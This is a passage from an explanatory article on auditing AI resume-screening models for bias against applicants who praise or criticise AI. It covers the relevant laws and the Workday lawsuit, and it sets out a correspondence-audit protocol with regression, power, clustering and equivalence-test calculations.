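If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require results by age, disability or religion.

In the example above, the auditor would report an impact ratio of 0.91 for women, but the published summary would not show the 20-point penalty for scepticism that led to it. If men and women had expressed scepticism equally often, the ratio would have been 1.00 even with the same penalty.

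According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the city's fines run to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found its enforcement ineffective. In Connecticut, Mills reports, employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

The EU's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, report accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to assign people to oversee the software and tell applicants about its use. The Act does not prescribe a bias statistic, such as the impact ratio, or a test of opinions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed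 them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over AI screening has not yet produced a ruling on whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley and other job seekers allege that tools sold by Workday, a maker of HR software, disadvantaged applicants because of race, age, disability and sex. Their claims do not concern applicants' opinions. One plaintiff's disability claim alleges that such tools can infer poor health from details such as medical leave. In June 2026, a judge allowed that allegation into the case without deciding whether it was true. A remark about AI could stand in for sex or religion in the same indirect way.

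In May 2025 the federal court in San Francisco provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to sue Workday together, and more than 15,000 have joined. The requirements for provisional approval are low, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the court looks more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law.

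On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims and to reject proposed nationwide classes that it says could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says that plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

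A correspondence audit could fill part of that gap, since an auditor who writes the resumes can vary the signs of age and doesn't need applicants' records. Workday's own tests won't fill it. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the company could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An outside auditor would still need access to the product as employers had configured it at the time, and the audit couldn't show that the software had scored any particular plaintiff.

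## What would a convincing audit look like?

A convincing audit would use full resumes written by people and vary only the stated opinion of AI. It would cover enough jobs, opinion sentences and models that the result wouldn't depend on any single one. Nobody appears to have run such an audit. Mao and colleagues tested attitudes, but only on short introductions that GPT-4o had rewritten. Gao and colleagues used thousands of real postings, but they varied only names and gave the models short profiles instead of full resumes. An auditor could combine the attitude test from the first study with the real postings from the second.

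### The protocol in order

The numbers below suit an audit that aims to detect a callback gap of about 1 percentage point in each model.

1. Draw 2,400 recent job postings at random, 150 from each of 16 occupations. Include some occupations where AI matters little, such as chef, and some where it matters a lot, such as data analyst.
2. Collect 480 full resumes that people wrote, 30 per occupation, with their permission. Remove identifying details and any mention of AI, then assign four resumes to each posting.
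3. For each posting, edit the work histories to show zero, two, four, six or eight years of relevant experience, chosen at random. Remove a required qualification from one resume in ten.
4. Have several people write 100 matched pairs of lines about AI, one favourable and one critical, and have blind raters check them. Make two copies of each resume under the same name and insert one line of a randomly chosen pair into each. In half of the cases, both copies also state an AI skill.
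5. For a random quarter of the resumes, add copies with a neutral line, with no opinion, and with the placebo lines about video calls and quick decisions.
6. For each resume, choose at random one of three prompts and one of three employer descriptions (keen on AI, wary of AI, or silent about it). Use the same choice for all its copies.
7. Register the hypotheses and the analysis publicly.
8. Send every copy to ten current models in separate requests, asking for a yes or no in one request and a score from 0 to 100 in another.

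This produces 9,600 favourable-critical pairs per model. With the extra copies, the audit takes about 67,000 requests per model and 672,000 in total, roughly as many as Gao and colleagues made for their race audit.

Collecting hundreds of resumes is the slowest part, but a handful wouldn't be enough. Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, warn that an audit built on a few templates applies only to the kinds of people those templates represent. Step 3 includes unqualified applicants, as Yashwant and colleagues suggest. Without them, an audit could show that a line critical of AI gets a qualified applicant rejected, but not that a favourable line gets an unqualified one accepted.

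A convincing audit would ask for a score as well as a yes or no, even though this takes extra requests. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs and found that scores generally distinguished changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did. An audit should also have experts confirm that the resume meant to be stronger in each pair is stronger, as 15 experts did for that study.

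Lahey and Beasley would object to step 4, because they advise against running a study if its signal is something applicants don't normally put on a resume. Employers may react to the oddness. The copies with no opinion only partly solve this problem, because criticism may look odder than praise. It would help to put the lines where real applicants give such opinions, for example in the answer to a question about AI on the application form.

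The auditor should also leave the randomness in the models' answers at the setting employers use. Switching it off to reduce noise turns a 51% chance of a yes into a certain yes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which this rounding triples the variance that repeating a question can't remove. Averaging repeated answers is a safer way to reduce noise. In the same example, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half.

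### What to register

Registration matters more for language models than for human employers because extra comparisons are so easy to run. Three prompts, three employer descriptions, ten models and 16 occupations give 1,440 comparisons. Even if no model had any preference, about 72 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends naming one or a few main tests in advance and labelling everything else exploratory. The main test here could be the gap in yes-or-no decisions between favourable and critical copies in each model. With ten models, the auditor can apply the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next smallest with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

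Lin also suggests registering the plan for testing the materials first, and then the final experiment. That lets the auditor improve the lines about AI without tuning them to produce a gap. The published record should include the exact prompts, raw answers, model versions and dates, along with any prompts the auditor tried and dropped.

### The regression

For each model, the auditor fits this equation to the favourable and critical copies:

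accepted = *a* + *b* × favourable + *c* × skill + *d* × (favourable × skill) + *e* × years + error

"Accepted" is 100 for a yes and 0 for a no, so the coefficients are in percentage points. "Favourable" is 1 if the line is favourable to AI and 0 if it is critical. "Skill" is 1 if the resume lists an AI skill, and "years" is the number of years of experience shown.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Invented value |
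|---|---|---|
| *a* | Acceptance rate of a critic with no stated AI skill and no experience | 20 |
| *b* | Callback gap when neither copy states an AI skill | +6 |
| *c* | Benefit to a critic of stating the skill | +9 |
| *d* | Change in the callback gap when both copies state the skill | −4 |
| *e* | Benefit of one more year of experience | +2 |

With these values, enthusiasts lead critics by 6 points when the resume states no AI skill and by 2 points (*b* + *d*) when it does. Skill inference predicts a negative *d*.

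The same equation expresses the gap in years of experience:

years needed to offset the critical line = *b* / *e* = 6 / 2 = 3

A critic would need three more years of experience to be accepted as often as an enthusiast, or one more year if both had shown the skill. Employers can more easily judge whether an opinion should count as much as three years of work than whether a 6-point gap is large. Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same conversion for White names. However, the result depends on *e*, the number of points that a year of experience adds to the acceptance rate. If a year added only half a point, the same 6-point gap would equal 12 years, so the auditor should report *e* as well.

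The equation assumes that every year of experience adds the same amount, and the auditor can check this using the five experience levels. These levels also let the auditor apply Neumark's correction, in case the model's judgements of critics vary more than its judgements of other applicants. Adding terms for the employer description and its interaction with attitude would show whether the gap changes direction between employers.

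A logistic regression with a separate term for each pair would be a mistake. As Lahey and Beasley explain, it drops every case in which both applicants got the same answer, so it overstates the difference in treatment.

### How many pairs does the audit need?

A common target is 80% power at the 5% level. If the true gap is as large as the auditor hopes to detect, the audit then has an 80% chance of finding a significant result. For McNemar's test, the manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions* gives a formula that comes to:

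*n* = [(1.96 × √*D* + 0.84 × √(*D* − *G*²)) / *G*]²

Here *n* is the number of independent pairs, *D* is the share of pairs that are discordant, and *G* is the gap, both as proportions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 6% of pairs discordant, as for GPT-3.5-turbo in the audit by Gao and colleagues, a 2-point gap requires:

*n* = [(1.96 × √0.06 + 0.84 × √0.0596) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,170

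Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many resume pairs. The number needed also depends on the share of discordant pairs, which ranged from 2.3% to 15% across the models that Gao and colleagues tested.

| Discordant pairs | Pairs for a 2-point gap | Pairs for a 1-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 450 | 1,800 |
| 6% | 1,170 | 4,700 |
| 15% | 2,900 | 11,800 |

*Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test* found this formula fairly accurate and usually slightly conservative. The version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference has less power, as *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* shows, but it needs only about 200 more pairs to detect a 1-point gap. If the audit tests ten models, detecting a 1-point gap under the strictest step of the Holm correction takes about 8,000 independent pairs instead of 4,700.

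These figures are for the overall gap. Only half of the pairs can be used to estimate *b*, so estimating it as precisely takes twice as many pairs. Estimating *d* takes four times as many pairs as the overall gap, because *d* is the difference between two gaps that are each estimated from half of the data. An audit just large enough to detect a 1-point overall gap can therefore detect a *d* of about 2 points.

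### Why 9,600 pairs may be worth far fewer

Pairs that share a posting, a base resume or a sentence aren't independent, so the audit needs more of them. Lahey and Beasley give the adjustment:

pairs needed = independent pairs × [1 + (pairs per group − 1) × ICC]

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Lahey and Beasley suggest assuming an ICC of 0.10 to 0.30 when there is no pilot study. With four pairs per posting, detecting a 1-point gap would then take 6,100 to 8,900 pairs instead of 4,700. Those estimates may be too high for a language model, since grouping by posting made no practical difference to Gao and colleagues' results.

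Sentences are a bigger problem because each of the 100 sentence pairs appears in 96 of the 9,600 resume pairs. Even an ICC of 0.01 nearly doubles the number of resume pairs needed, so the 9,600 pairs give only as much information as about 4,900 independent ones, which is just enough to detect a 1-point gap before the Holm correction. With only 40 sentence pairs at the same ICC, no number of resume pairs could give more information than 4,000 independent ones.

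Nobody has measured the ICC for sentences about AI. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway models' judgements, estimated an ICC of 0.066 for the items its models judged. If the ICC for sentences about AI were the same, the 9,600 pairs would provide only as much information as about 1,300 independent pairs, and the audit could detect a 2-point gap but not a 1-point one. A pilot study should therefore estimate the ICC before the auditors choose the number of sentences.

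Base resumes form groups too, with 20 pairs each. The three kinds of group (postings, resumes and sentences) overlap, since one resume goes to many postings and one sentence goes into many resumes. Ordinary clustered standard errors can't handle this overlap, but a mixed-effects model can, because it estimates the variation between groups of each kind separately. The model assumes that pairs are equally alike in every group of the same kind. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking this assumption by comparing the model's results with clustered standard errors.

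### When can an auditor generalise about "LLMs"?

For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as roughly one observation. If gaps for AI attitudes vary across models as much as the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues measured, the average gap would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points with four models, 0.8 with ten and 0.5 with twenty.

Lin advises that an audit of fewer than about five LLMs should draw conclusions only about those LLMs, and that a mixed-effects model needs around 20 LLMs to estimate the variation between them reliably. With ten, the auditor should report each LLM's gap separately and treat the average as a rough guide. Even 20 would not be a random sample, because developers learn from each other's methods and train on much of the same text.

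### How to show that there is no meaningful effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that attitude has no effect, because a small audit could easily miss one. Lakens (2017) recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The auditor has to set that limit in advance. A limit of 1 percentage point would mean that at most one critic in a hundred loses an interview over the opinion, the same effect as half a year of experience in the invented example. Setting the limit is a value judgement, so employers and applicants' groups should have a say in it.

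The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests. One asks whether the gap is reliably below +1 point and the other whether it is reliably above −1. At the 5% level, both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. Suppose an audit finds a gap of 0.2 points:

| Independent pairs | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | −1.1 to +1.5 | Unclear |
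| 4,900 | 0.35 | −0.4 to +0.8 | No meaningful gap |

Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the larger audit supports a finding of no meaningful effect. If the true gap is zero and 6% of pairs are discordant, an audit needs about 5,100 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of reaching that finding.

*TST Tutorial*, by Isager and Fitzgerald, extends the method to test whether an effect is below, within or above the range that doesn't matter. With a 1-point limit, a gap of 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.1 would be highly significant but too small to matter. The auditor should run the test for each employer description as well as overall, because opposite gaps could cancel out.

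### A benchmark from human recruiters

A model's penalty equivalent to three years' experience means something different if human recruiters impose the same one. Gao and colleagues compared their models with the employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, but those employers had read different applications some years earlier. A matched test would give recruiters the same postings, resumes, employer descriptions and questions as the models.

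Each recruiter should see only one version of any resume, which rules out the more efficient paired design. Lahey and Beasley note that people who see both versions may compare them directly, which probably makes them discriminate less. If recruiters accept about half of the applicants, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 judgements of each version, or 157 recruiters reading 20 applications each, before allowing for clustering. Detecting a 1-point gap would take 25 times as many, so the human benchmark will be much less precise than the audit of the models.

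Lin warns against comparing people's scores directly with a model's, since a 70 from one may not mean the same as a 70 from the other. It is better to convert each score gap into years of experience, which measures the gap against how much the same screener values experience. The recruiters would also know that nobody's job was at stake, so their answers may not match what they do at work.

### What different results would mean

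| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| A gap when resumes state no AI skill, and none when they do | The model probably infers low skill from criticism of AI, a guess employers can check against job performance |
| The same gap with and without stated skill, and none for the placebos | The model penalises the opinion itself or expects critics to refuse AI tools |
| A similar gap for the lines about video calls | The model reacts to criticism or negative wording, whatever the subject |
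| Enthusiasts do better with employers keen on AI, critics with wary ones | The model matches applicants to the employer description |
| A large gap in some models and none in others | The finding applies to those models, not to LLMs in general |
| No meaningful gap for any model or employer description, although missing qualifications lower acceptance | Attitude has little effect under the conditions tested |
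| An interval that includes both zero and gaps above 1 point | The audit was too small or used too few sentences |
| Recruiters and models show similar gaps in years of experience | The models treat critics much as recruiters do, which doesn't make the penalty fair |
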